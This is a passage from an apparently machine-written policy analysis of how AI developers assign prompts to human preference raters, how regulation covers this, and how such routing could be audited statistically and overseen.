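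Developers could also describe routing in other rows, such as those for the reasons behind key design choices in training and for measures against identifiable biases in the data. But the form's example of a good description of training suggests that the Commission didn't have raters in mind. In that example, a developer trains a model on "a dataset of human preferences" to align it with human values, and doesn't have to specify whose preferences the dataset contains.

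The Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, noted that the final version of the code had more detail about what developers should disclose on how they obtained and selected data. It recommended making the data supply chain traceable, including the human labor in it. It also wanted the documentation to be machine-readable so that regulators could easily compare companies.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sees the annotation row only if it requests it. National authorities must make their requests through the AI Office. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary for the regulator's task, and the regulator must protect trade secrets. These limits are reasonable for commercially sensitive material, but they make it unlikely that the AI Office would discover a routing problem by reading the forms,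 since it would first need a reason to request the information.

#### Companies that build on a model

AI developers must give some information, without being asked, to companies that build products on their models. The AI Act's list, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, and how it works with other software. The form adds the types of data, broad categories of source, and the methods of cleaning and processing the data, but it leaves out the row on annotation.

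Suppose a company wants to build an app that answers patients' questions about their medicines. It will learn the model's license and maximum input size from these documents, but not whether doctors, pharmacists or generalists judged the model's medical answers in training. That information would help it decide how much testing to do. A large customer might obtain it by contract, but a small one probably could not.

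#### High-risk systems

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are more promising, at least as written. Providers must properly manage operations including annotation and labeling, and must examine possible biases. Their technical documentation must describe the labeling procedures where relevant. This arguably covers assignment, since it would be difficult to describe a labeling procedure fully without explaining who received which items.

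However, these rules don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The law firm Cooley reports that the amendment came into force on July 27, 2026. According to the trade association Leaseurope, the rules will now apply from December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028, for systems embedded in products.

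The rules also won't cover most of the rater judgments discussed here. A general chatbot isn't high-risk just because people ask it about dying or politics. And if a company builds a high-risk system on someone else's model, it may be unable to describe how raters judged that model's answers, because the developer doesn't have to tell it. The documentation form partly allows for this, since national authorities can request information through the AI Office when they check a high-risk system built on another company's model. A regulator could then know more about the raters than the company responsible for the system does.

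#### California

AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to post a summary of their training data on their websites. The summary covers matters including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the data includes copyrighted or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data.

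The law does require developers to describe the types of labels used in any dataset that includes them. A company could meet this requirement for its preference data by stating that each label records which of two answers a person preferred. It would not have to describe the person or explain why that person received the prompt.

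## How could a routing policy be audited?

A developer's full labeling procedure would show an auditor which raters were supposed to judge which prompts. To find out whether those assignments changed any labels, the auditor also needs a log of who actually judged what, and some prompts that the developer assigned to raters at random. The developer has to arrange both before the raters start work, because nobody can reconstruct them reliably afterwards.

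### What the log should contain

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes that organizations keep a time-stamped record of decisions throughout a model's life, with any later edits detectable. The record includes approvals and waivers as well as datasets and training runs, so an investigator can see what changed and who authorized it. If the model is trained on human feedback, the record should also cover how the developer collected that feedback and which preference datasets and reward models it produced. The proposal is general, and a routing audit would also need an entry for every judgment.

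| What to record | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Prompt category, and who or what chose it | Find prompts that a different topic label would have sent to other experts |
| Eligible pool, and each rater's chance of getting the prompt | Estimate what another rule would have produced |
| Pseudonymous rater identifier | Check whether a few people account for a result |
| Rater's tier at the time | Compare generalists with experts |
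| Reason for the assignment | Distinguish a written rule from a manager's choice or a short queue |
| Skips | See which prompts raters decline and who gets them next |
| Escalations | Compare the first judgment with the final one |
| Overrides | See whose judgment a reviewer replaced |
| Date of each rule change | Compare labels from before and after |

Google and GlobalLogic could use a log like this to show what happened to the prompts that raters skipped under the old rule. The log must keep the original judgment when a reviewer changes it, since otherwise an override looks like agreement.

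Keeping such records seems feasible. *Trinity-RFT* (2025), an open framework for training language models, already includes automatic routing of annotation tasks and versioned storage that tracks where preferences came from. Vendors presumably have much of this information anyway, because they have to pay raters.

### Sending some prompts to a second pool

Even a perfect log can't make up for a lack of overlap between pools. A randomized crossover creates that overlap by sending a random sample of the prompts in a category to a pool that would not normally receive them.

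Suppose the developer in the earlier invented example has 1,000 end-of-life prompts, each with a frank and a cautious answer. The specialist team would normally judge them all. For the audit, the software sends 100 to the qualified pool and the rest to the specialists, without revealing which prompts belong to the test. The auditor then compares how often each pool preferred the frank answer. With real data, someone who hasn't seen the judgments must first mark which answer in each pair is franker, so that nobody can choose a definition of "frank" to suit the result.

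The 95% margin on the difference between the pools is

margin = 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which the pools prefer the frank answer, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of judgments. If both rates are near 50%, this gives 1.96 × √(0.25/900 + 0.25/100) = 0.103, or about 10 percentage points.

| Prompts in the category | Sent to the second pool | Margin, in percentage points |
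|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10.3 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 6.2 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 5.2 |
| 27,000 | 2,700 | 2.0 |

In the example, the specialists prefer the frank answer 31% of the time and the qualified pool prefers it 64% of the time. A test with 1,000 prompts would easily detect that 33-point difference but would probably miss a 7-point one, which could still change the winner where opinion is closely divided. The margin of error depends mostly on the smaller group, so with only 100 prompts crossed over, it would stay near 10 points even if the specialists judged a million.

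An auditor who runs this test on 20 categories should expect about one to show a "significant" difference by chance, so a surprising result needs a second test.

A developer can also have both pools judge the same prompts, which costs more but shows which individual labels would change. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports such a comparison at ICML, a machine learning conference. The organizers randomly assigned reviewers to a conservative or a permissive policy on using language models, and 940 papers received reviews from both groups. Reviews under the permissive policy were 199 characters longer on average, with a 95% interval of 44 to 354, but the policy had little effect on the scores. An audit of routing could likewise find that the choice of pool hardly matters for some categories.

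*Contrastive ESA* (2026), which describes a method for judging several translations at once, measures how closely different raters agree and how closely one rater's repeated judgments agree. Both measurements would also help an auditor. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that developers could learn something about consistency with little extra work by repeating a small subset of items.

### When a few raters make many judgments

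The margin formula treats every judgment as independent, but one rater usually makes many. If five people judge all 100 crossed-over prompts, the result depends heavily on which five they are. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply to groups of workers who share the same conditions. For judgments grouped by rater, it is

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

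where m is the number of judgments per rater. The correlation ρ is 0 if a rater's judgments are no more alike than those of different raters, and 1 if each rater always chooses the same way. With 20 judgments per rater and a ρ of 0.1, D is 2.9, so 100 judgments are worth about 34 independent ones. If this applies to both pools, the margin grows from 10 points to 18. Spreading the 100 prompts over 20 raters instead of five would bring it down to about 13.

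Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write that nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF raters. In the hypothetical pool of qualified raters, where two groups differ sharply over frankness, the correlation would be about 0.27, and the margin would be even wider.

In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) ran simulations based on real ratings, including ratings of social media comments that people had rated in batches of 20. When they ignored the batches, 500 ratings were enough to tell a model from a deliberately degraded copy on seven of eight measures. When they accounted for the batches, four of those seven measures needed 2,500 ratings and the other three needed 1,000. They could account for the batches only because the data included persistent rater identifiers.

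How a developer assigns raters also affects whether an evaluation gives the same result when repeated. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) studied this at Google using machine translation in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. Professional translators marked errors in translations of 181 documents, produced by 15 systems for German and 13 for Chinese. Three raters judged each translation, from pools of seven for German and six for Chinese, producing nearly 140,000 ratings of short passages. The researchers then drew subsets of these ratings to simulate smaller studies under different assignment rules. They called a rule stable if every pair of systems that differed significantly in one study ranked in the same order in a repeat study.

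Compared with unrestricted assignment, giving all the translations of a document to the same rater roughly doubled stability for German and greatly improved it for Chinese. Without this rule, a lenient rater may happen to receive most of one system's translations. Giving raters equal workloads improved stability for German but reduced it for Chinese. The researchers attribute this difference to the Chinese raters, who agreed more on the overall ranking of systems but less on individual documents.

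The finding about grouping matters most when people score one answer at a time, because raters who compare two answers already see both. It shows that assignment can change a company's ranking of its models just because some raters are harsher than others. But Riley and colleagues acknowledge that stable results can still be inaccurate. A company that always used the same few like-minded raters might get very stable results that few other people would agree with.

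Riley and colleagues found that, for a fixed budget, it is better to collect one rating each on many documents than two each on half as many. Pandita and colleagues recommend more raters per item. The studies probably differ because Riley and colleagues averaged experts' assessments of translations, while Pandita and colleagues used ratings of safety, toxicity and offensiveness, on which people disagree more. For contested prompts, using more raters per item seems safer.

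### Estimating what another rule would have produced

A developer can't try every possible routing rule. But if the log includes the chance that each rater had of getting each prompt, an auditor can estimate the results of rules that the developer never used. Statisticians call this off-policy estimation. Each judgment gets a weight:

weight = chance of this assignment under the new rule / chance under the old rule

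The estimate is the sum of the weighted judgments divided by the number of judgments.

Suppose the developer wants to know what would happen if the two pools shared the end-of-life prompts equally. Under the old rule, a prompt had a 90% chance of going to the specialists and a 10% chance of going to the qualified pool. Each specialist judgment is therefore weighted by 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and each qualified-pool judgment by 0.5/0.1 = 5. The specialists chose the frank answer 279 times in 900, and the qualified pool chose it 64 times in 100. The estimated rate under the new rule is (279 × 0.56 + 64 × 5)/1,000, or about 47.5%. The margin of error is about 5 points even before any correction for repeat raters, so the auditor couldn't tell which answer would win.

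Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) used this method on real assignments in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*. Some computer science conferences had found reviewers conspiring to get each other's papers. To make this harder, organizers limited the chance that any one reviewer would get a given paper, then drew the assignments at random within those limits. Saveski and colleagues used that randomness to estimate how other assignment rules would have performed.

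They studied a workshop with 95 papers and 35 reviewers, where the limit was 50%. They also studied one stage of the 2022 AAAI conference, with 8,450 papers and 3,145 reviewers, where the limit was 52%. They measured quality by reviewers' own reports of their expertise and confidence. The workshop had given equal weight to reviewers' stated preferences and to the similarity between a paper and the reviewer's past work. Raising the weight on similarity to between 75% and 90% would have significantly increased reported expertise. AAAI weighed similarity against subject area, with 75% of the weight on similarity. Low weights on similarity gave worse matches there, but it was unclear whether going well above 75% would help. The randomness itself reduced reported expertise only slightly.

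The method can't directly estimate results for matches that the old rule never allowed. Saveski and colleagues first filled in the worst and best possible scores for these matches, but at AAAI the resulting range was too wide to be useful. They then narrowed it by assuming, for instance, that a reviewer who matches a paper better on every count will report at least as much expertise. This assumption held for 76% to 80% of the comparable pairs they could check. A developer who sends every medical prompt to physicians would face the same difficulty, because reweighting can't recover judgments that generalists never had a chance to make. Giving generalists a 1% chance of receiving each prompt would help, but under a new rule that shared the prompts equally between the two groups, each generalist judgment would get a weight of 50, so a few generalists could determine the estimate.

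Missing reviews caused further problems. If a reviewer submitted nothing, the researchers assumed the reason was unrelated to the match. If a reviewer completed only some reviews, the researchers considered the best and worst cases for the missing ones, since people may drop the papers that suit them least. Raters may skip prompts for the same reason, so an auditor who ignores skips could get a misleading estimate.

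When applied to raters, the method estimates how labels would change, but not how a model trained on them would change. A developer could also train a second reward model on the reweighted judgments and compare it with the original.

### Measuring raters' discretion

Pools may also differ in qualities other than frankness. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) propose measures that cover many of them. They use "discretion" to mean raters' freedom to decide which answer is better.

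Their method compares two answers against each principle in a list. If every principle that favours an answer favours the same one, a rater who chooses the other has used discretion "arbitrarily." If the principles conflict, the rater's choice shows which one the rater puts first. From many choices, the method ranks the principles much as chess ratings rank players. The difference between two rankings is the share of principle pairs that they put in opposite orders.

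Buyl and colleagues tested these measures on Anthropic's harmlessness data and on PKU-SafeRLHF, another public dataset. They used 21 principles, and GPT-4o decided which answer fitted each one. Where the principles were unanimous, human labels went against them in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's data and in 14% to 20% in PKU-SafeRLHF, depending on which question the raters had answered. These figures are hard to interpret, because the principles weren't the raters' instructions and GPT-4o can misjudge what counts as cruel or unhelpful. When the researchers scored GPT-4o as a rater, it went against the principles less than 1% of the time. This is expected, because GPT-4o had also judged which answer fitted each principle.

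Comparing rankings may be more useful. PKU-SafeRLHF has separate labels for overall preference, helpfulness and safety. The ranking based on safety labels ordered 32% of pairs of principles differently from the overall ranking, and the ranking based on helpfulness labels ordered 26% differently. An auditor could calculate the same percentage for two rater pools and compare it with these figures, to see whether changing the raters affects the ranking as much as changing the question does. Buyl and colleagues treated all human raters in a dataset as one annotator, so using their measures to compare pools remains a proposal.

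### Testing for the effects of working conditions

The crossover test treats each pool's preferences as fixed. Saveski and colleagues make the related assumption that a review does not depend on which other papers the reviewer received. Both assumptions would fail if distressing conditions change what raters prefer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that they do, and predict a growing preference for answers that offer immediate and unconditional validation.

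In one of their illustrations, raters make a fifth of all judgments under such conditions, which raise their preference for the validating answer by 15 percentage points. Across all judgments, the rate at which raters prefer that answer rises by 3 points. If that rate started at 50%, the reward gap would be only 0.12, but with the weak training penalty from the earlier example (β of 0.1), a model that initially gave the two answers equally often would give the validating one 77% of the time after training.

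The most direct test is to check whether a rater's preference for validation grows with exposure. An auditor would need access to individual raters' records and would need to know what each rater had seen beforehand. Random assignment would again help by separating the effect of exposure from changes in the kind of work raters receive.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also plan a test that outsiders could run on a model's answers. It collects at least five answers to each of 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and ambiguous safety cases. It measures, among other things, how early an answer first validates the user's feelings and how much validation it offers for each practical suggestion. They describe a pilot on three versions of one open model but report no results. The arithmetic is sound under its assumptions, but the psychological effect is untested in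 preference raters. Most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling.

Even a positive result from the pilot would not show that raters' distress was the cause. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that a company may have made its model warm on purpose, or that a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) may have changed its tone.

### What outsiders can tell from data and behaviour

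Outsiders face the same obstacle when they try to infer a routing rule from a model's answers. Suppose a model gives the frank answer 64% of the time. In the invented example, a pool that is 72% group A would produce this rate with a β of 1, and so would a pool that is 59% group A with a β of 0.5. A written guideline in favour of frankness could have the same effect with any pool.

A pattern across subjects, such as frankness about debt but caution about dying, is slightly more informative, but it could result from different instructions rather than different raters. Behaviour like this can give an auditor a reason to ask for the log, and may help them choose which categories to test first.

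Outsiders can learn more from released judgments than from a model's behaviour. If a dataset identifies raters and two pools judged the same items, outsiders can compare the pools directly, as Jha did. If it includes dates, they can look for sudden changes in what raters preferred. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest checking whether these changes coincide with events such as a new rubric or a change in vendor policy. But new instructions, different prompts or a new model writing the answers could also cause a sudden change, even if routing stayed the same.

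### Cost and privacy

If crossed-over prompts go to the second pool instead of the first, the developer pays only the difference in rates, but labels from less qualified raters would enter the training data. A careful developer would exclude those labels and pay for replacements.

Testing 20 categories with 400 crossed-over prompts each would take 8,000 extra judgments. At Price's estimate of $1 to more than $10 per judgment, these would cost roughly $8,000 to $80,000 or more, compared with about $500,000 for the data contract Lambert describes. Longer tasks would cost far more. *VeriWeb* (2025) paid $50 for each demonstration of a web task, which generally took one to two hours, and 8,000 tasks at that price would cost $400,000. A developer could save money by testing only categories where a dispute over values seems likely. There is little point in asking generalists about drug doses, and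 raters should not receive distressing prompts they have not agreed to see.

The log also creates a privacy risk. Replacing names with codes may not hide the identity of a palliative care physician in Manila who works on Sunday nights, particularly in a small specialist pool. The judgments themselves can reveal a rater's religious or political views, and a vendor could use them to drop raters who often disagree.

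*The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), a plan for testing translation into two languages spoken in Namibia, would protect raters' identities and publish their dialect, region, age band and profession only in aggregate. This is sensible for publication, although readers could still identify someone from aggregate data if there were very few raters. It isn't enough for an audit, because aggregate data doesn't show which rater judged which translation.

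One answer is to give people different levels of access. The vendor could keep the list that links codes to names, the auditor could examine individual records on the developer's own systems, and the public could see only the differences between pools, with very small groups merged. Ojewale and colleagues similarly call for clear permissions for consulting an audit trail.

Persistent identifiers remain a problem, because each additional judgment under the same code makes a rater easier to recognize. A vendor could issue new codes for each audit period. Auditors could then still correct for repeat raters, but they could no longer track the effects of distressing work across periods.

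## Who should judge which prompts, and who should oversee the choice?

A crossover test can show that two groups of raters prefer different answers to a dying man's question, but not which group should have judged them. The right group depends on what the developer wanted raters for, which developers rarely make clear.

### Three roles for a rater

Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. In the first, extension, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide themselves. A good rater predicts what the designers would choose, and the designers can overrule any label they think is wrong. Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences" and answered raters' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room.

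In the second role, raters supply evidence about a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or about a community's views, such as whether people find a word offensive. When raters disagree with designers, the designers have reason to change their minds. Coyne reads Anthropic's 2022 work as mostly using raters this way, because Anthropic let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" largely for themselves.

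In the third role, raters have authority, meaning that the developer has a reason to follow their decision because of who they are, whether or not they are likely to be right. Coyne thinks a lone rater can't have this authority. A group might have it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has agreed to defer to them.

Coyne discusses which raters to admit and how to check their work, but not which prompts each admitted rater should get. Each role still suggests an answer.

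| Role | Whom to admit | Who should get a prompt | When to remove someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who can predict the developer's judgment | Whoever predicts it best on that subject, with new kinds of case going to the developer | When they keep departing from the developer's judgment |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Whoever knows most about the question | When they do badly on questions with checkable answers |
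| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | A random selection from that community | When they are careless or dishonest |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Several members, chosen at random | When they are careless or dishonest |

The strictest limits on routing come from the question of who has the authority to judge a prompt. A pool of 1,000 people could mirror the public exactly, yet a topic rule might send every prompt about religion to the 20 members with theology degrees. The developer could truthfully call its pool representative, although no representative group would have judged those prompts. Letting raters skip prompts freely could have a similar effect if devout raters, or those who dislike religion, tend to skip those prompts.

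How to treat dissent also depends on the rater's role. A rater in the extension role who keeps departing from company policy is doing the job badly, even if the policy is wrong. A rater who disagrees with the others about a fact may be mistaken, or may know something they don't. Coyne points out that the people best placed to foresee a harm are often those who would suffer it. If raters are supposed to represent a community's views, removing dissenters misrepresents those views. If raters have authority, removing dissenters excludes some of the people who were supposed to make the decision.

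### Why agreement tests undercut representation

Coyne calls a mixture of authority and extension "flatly inconsistent." Under authority, raters speak for the public and have to be independent of the designers. Selecting them for agreement with the designers, as extension does, removes that independence.

Suppose a company recruits 1,000 people at random, and they split evenly on whether its chatbot should give opinions about abortion. The company thinks it shouldn't. It then tests everyone on how well they agree with its staff, and 90% of those who share the company's view pass, as do 30% of the others. That leaves 600 people, 450 of whom agree with the company, so a vote among them would support it by three to one even though the public is evenly divided. The same test would be sensible if the company wanted people to apply its policy and described them as doing that.

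Coyne worries more about what developers tell the public. A developer that claims to rely on experts or the public seems to share responsibility for the results, but it keeps control if it picks raters who agree with it and overrules those who don't. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering." For example, a company whose chatbot gave a suicidal user bad advice could point to a panel of clinicians, even though it had chosen them and written the guidelines they followed. Coyne sees this as a reason to consider the extension role, which leaves responsibility with the developer.

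An outsider could check for this by asking the developer for cases where the raters' view prevailed over its own. If there are none, the raters probably had little authority, though the two sides may have rarely disagreed.

Vague instructions can mix the roles by accident. The InstructGPT contractors had to judge whether answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless." Coyne argues that they could not tell whether to apply the company's standards, the community's or their own, and suggests that this confusion may partly explain why raters so often disagree.

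### One prompt, three roles

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset from OpenAI, includes an invented message from a parent who needs "to talk to my child about our beliefs on being gay." The parent asks for help but doesn't say what those beliefs are.

If raters extend the company's judgment, this prompt should go to people who know the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, and they should prefer the answer that fits it best. If the Spec called for neutrality, a rater who thinks a chatbot should always defend gay relationships would still have to mark down an answer that did so, and OpenAI could fairly remove a rater who refused.

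If raters supply evidence, the choice of raters depends on what the evidence is about. Child psychologists and gay adults who grew up in religious families may know how a parent's words affect a child who turns out to be gay. A developer that wanted to know what parents consider acceptable would need a sample of parents instead. The family's location isn't clear from the message, and parents in the Netherlands might well answer differently from parents in Kenya. Reporting only the majority view would hide how divided each sample was.

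If raters had authority, a randomly chosen panel would decide whether the chatbot should help a parent pass on beliefs that many people consider harmful. Psychologists could advise the panel but would have no special vote. This role seems to fit the moral question best, but children couldn't easily sit on the panel, and gay people would be a small minority of it. Coyne notes that small groups are sometimes thought to need more influence than their numbers would give them.

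CoVal's own criteria for this prompt show why one kind of rater may not be enough. About 1,000 people rated or wrote criteria for what a good answer should do, and the researchers reduced these to a compatible set of up to four per prompt. In this case, the answer should:

- encourage the parent to express unconditional love
- keep a neutral tone and avoid personal opinions
- affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as others
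- include conversation starters and a short script.

The developer can reasonably decide about the script. The effect of expressing love on a child is partly a factual question. The third criterion is a moral position, and it is hard to see how an answer could satisfy it while avoiding opinions. Splitting up the judgment, as Coyne recommends, would at least reveal that conflict. Somebody would then have to settle it, and Coyne acknowledges that this raises the question of roles again.

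A panel's authority also needs limits. Coyne recommends giving panels authority over political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should state who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Coyne worries that refusing is itself a politically sensitive choice. But the question of who won has a factual answer, and a representative panel could vote to withhold it. A developer that gave a panel authority would need to decide in advance whether the panel could do that.

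### What happened when developers asked the public

In 2023, Huang, Liao and colleagues ran the most ambitious public exercise so far, asking 1,002 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but the researchers could not balance it by race because their survey company did not track it. They also screened out people who had never read or talked about generative AI.

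Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, offensive or impossible to implement with this kind of training, which left 275. They grouped participants by how they had voted and found two clusters of opinion. They scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other.

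The cutoff was 0.723, so a statement needed about 85% support in both groups. A statement backed by 95% of one group and 55% of the other would score 0.52 and fail, even though its overall support would be about 82% if the first group were twice as large. The cutoff protects the smaller group from being outvoted, but it also removes the most divisive questions. The researchers set it so that the public's list would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

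The two lists of principles overlapped by roughly half. The public's list put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one on each list. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did about as well at language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its list, and they left the models to resolve conflicts between principles.

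The experiment shows that a company can train a model on rules that came largely from the public, but it gave the public no lasting authority. Law professor Abiri (2026) points out in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that the 79-page constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 does not mention the experiment. Abiri credits Anthropic with openness but argues that publishing rules is different from having the public's permission to set them.

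OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a more international exercise, which supplied the material for CoVal. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four answers per prompt for 5 to 20 prompts chosen by OpenAI. A third of them lived in the United States, and all had to read English. An AI model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

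OpenAI changed parts of the Model Spec as a result, but set other proposals aside after an internal review. It did not ask participants whether its proposed changes reflected their views. In Coyne's terms, OpenAI used the participants' input as evidence and kept the authority for itself. OpenAI was open about this and listed doubts about legitimacy among the work's limitations, so the process does not look like laundering.

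Turning the responses into a short list again favoured consensus. The full CoVal dataset keeps an average of 15.4 criteria per prompt, including contradictory ones. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter version often reflects participants' dominant views. When new and returning participants ranked fresh answers, scores based on the criteria predicted the group's combined preference between two answers about 75% of the time, but predicted an individual's preference only a little over 60% of the time. A chatbot trained to satisfy the short list could therefore please participants on average and still disappoint many of them.

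Anthropic has also consulted people without trying to sample the public. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes the company's talks with invited scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. One discussion led to an experiment in which Claude could call up a reminder of its ethical commitments during a task, and it misbehaved less often in several tests. Talking to people with relevant knowledge produced useful evidence, but they had no mandate to speak for anyone else.

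### The case for outside oversight

One argument for oversight is scale. Buyl and colleagues compare raters to judges, who also have to apply broad, conflicting principles. Courts develop precedents slowly, one case at a time, which leaves time to review and correct bad decisions. A single rater's decision matters much less than a judge's, but a model can learn a pattern from raters and repeat it in millions of conversations at once.

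Users also have no say in how developers pick raters. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's answers can try another, but can't choose one based on how its developer picks raters, because developers don't publish that. The child in the CoVal example may never have used a chatbot.

The supply chain makes this worse because it can leave no one with full knowledge of how prompts reach raters. The Nation (2025) reports that Google's vendor GlobalLogic is a subsidiary of Hitachi and finds some of its raters through staffing agencies. AlgorithmWatch found that projects at Outlier had code names such as Cabbage Patch, and that workers had signed non-disclosure agreements and were forbidden to discuss who the client might be. One worker in Portugal described getting an email at about 1 a.m. that tasks were available, and waking to find them gone. Such a queue favours people who are awake when tasks arrive,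 and a developer might never learn that its prompts were reaching mainly those people.

These arguments have limits. Newspapers also influence many people, and nobody makes them publish which editor handles which story. The comparison is imperfect, because anyone can read and criticise a newspaper's articles, while most chatbot answers are private. Coyne accepts that developers have a reputational and perhaps a free speech interest in how their models talk. The case for oversight also depends on how much routing changes chatbot answers, and the experiments on different groups of raters mostly found modest average effects. That supports checking contested subjects first, rather than every routine prompt.

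### Secrecy, gaming, privacy and cost

Chalkidis notes that companies treat preference data as property that gives them a competitive edge. A developer could still disclose that palliative care specialists judge its end-of-life prompts without revealing the vendor, the price or the prompts. This would protect most of what competitors want to know, but if the developer suddenly listed several hundred tax lawyers, they could guess what it planned to sell next. The developer could delay the disclosure until the product came out, but by then the assignments might have changed.

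Disclosure could also help people cheat. Applicants who know that a project wants nurses can claim to be nurses, and campaigners who know which pool judges prompts about abortion can try to join it. But secrecy hasn't kept impostors out of paid studies, and developers can reduce the risk by checking credentials, keeping test questions private and assigning prompts at random within a pool so that raters can't choose their subject. None of these measures would stop a large, organized group of real nurses from signing up to influence the ratings on one controversial subject.

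Raters could have good reasons to fear more record-keeping. The Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan group, had about 800 members within months of its founding in early 2025. Most kept their membership secret because they feared the platforms would retaliate, according to WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*. Oyange writes in *Empowering AI's Invisible Workforce* that companies already often ask data workers for images, voice recordings and biometric data to train models. Limits on what auditors can see and developers can publish would reduce the risk. But merging a six-person specialist panel into a larger group to protect its members would hide the panel that most needs checking.

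The extra judgments needed for an audit would probably cost much less than a typical data contract. But developers would also have to pay for lawyers, software and staff time, and get records from each vendor in the chain. A small company might pay nearly as much as a large one. Lawmakers could exempt developers with few users, though some small developers release models that many other companies build on.

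### Written principles and AI judges

The most serious objection to overseeing raters is that oversight should focus on the written principles used in training instead. By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both published long documents about how their models should behave. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that the document plays "a crucial role" in training. Fortune (2026) explains that Claude uses its principles to critique and revise its own answers, so training does not rely solely on human feedback. OpenAI describes its Model Spec as a public reference point that people can criticise and help improve. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate written principles much more easily than the "opaque choices" of crowdworkers.

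That is an advantage, but written principles conflict, and something has to determine which one takes priority. Buyl and colleagues cite Anthropic's explanation that, under its earlier constitution, the model drew one principle at a time when it judged an answer, so the document did not set the priorities. Raters' preferences can also influence how an AI judge interprets a rule. OpenAI wrote that the model it used to apply the Model Spec had earlier trained on data related to human preferences, which "likely influences its interpretation." Both models in the public constitution experiment learned helpfulness from the same human feedback, even though they followed different lists of principles.

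This shows that raters still had some influence in those cases, but outsiders can't measure how much they have on the newest models. If human judgments now have little effect on contested answers, money spent auditing raters would be better spent testing AI judges. A disclosure rule could avoid having to guess by requiring developers to report who or what judged each kind of prompt. A developer that used only an AI judge for political prompts would then say so and name the model.

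### What raters' organizations ask for

Raters have their own interests in how companies assign work, and some have organized to defend them. In the Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter*, Google's generalist raters and better-paid "super raters" ask mainly for fair pay bands, benefits and job security. They also warn that colleagues are turning down jobs as editors and reviewers because these bring little or no extra money. About 70% of promoted workers in their survey had received no raise. Low pay can therefore affect escalation, because the raters best at reviewing others' judgments may leave that job to people willing to do it for no extra pay.

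Approval ratings were a long-standing grievance on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Turkopticon's *Turkers demands to Mturk* asked Amazon to limit the damage when a requester rejected everyone's work at once, for example by counting only ten rejections a day. If a worker with 1,000 approved tasks and no rejections had 100 tasks rejected this way, their rating would fall to 90.9%, below the usual 95% requirement. Under the proposed limit, it would fall only to 99.0%. Amazon Mechanical Turk closed on September 30, 2026, but other platforms can have the same problem if they use ratings to control access.

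AFP (2025) reported that the Data Labelers Association in Kenya was planning a code of conduct for the major labeling platforms. The Standard's *Kenyan platform workers demand protection against exploitation* lists unjustified account suspension or deactivation among the complaints of a wider group of platform workers. An appeals process would help these workers and make it harder for a platform to remove careful dissenters unnoticed.

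The most direct standard on assignment comes from Fairwork, a research project that scores online work platforms. One of the ten points in Fairwork's *Cloudwork (Online Work) Principles* (2024) requires a platform to specify how it allocates work, including by algorithm, and to consult workers before making substantial changes. Another requires that freelancers can refuse tasks without harming their rating.

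Workers' right to refuse prompts can conflict with good sampling. If raters may freely refuse prompts about homosexuality, the remaining judgments will come from people willing to discuss it. A developer could record refusals and invite replacements with similar backgrounds, though it could never be sure that they shared the views of those who refused. This would still be better than forcing people to judge distressing material.

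None of these demands is for a say in which kinds of people should judge which prompts. Raters mostly want fair access to work, while users have an interest in whose preferences the model learns, so consulting one group doesn't replace consulting the other.

### Four forms of oversight

Disclosure and outside review could take several forms, and they would reveal quite different things.

| Option | What it would reveal | Who would learn it | Main costs |
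|---|---|---|---|
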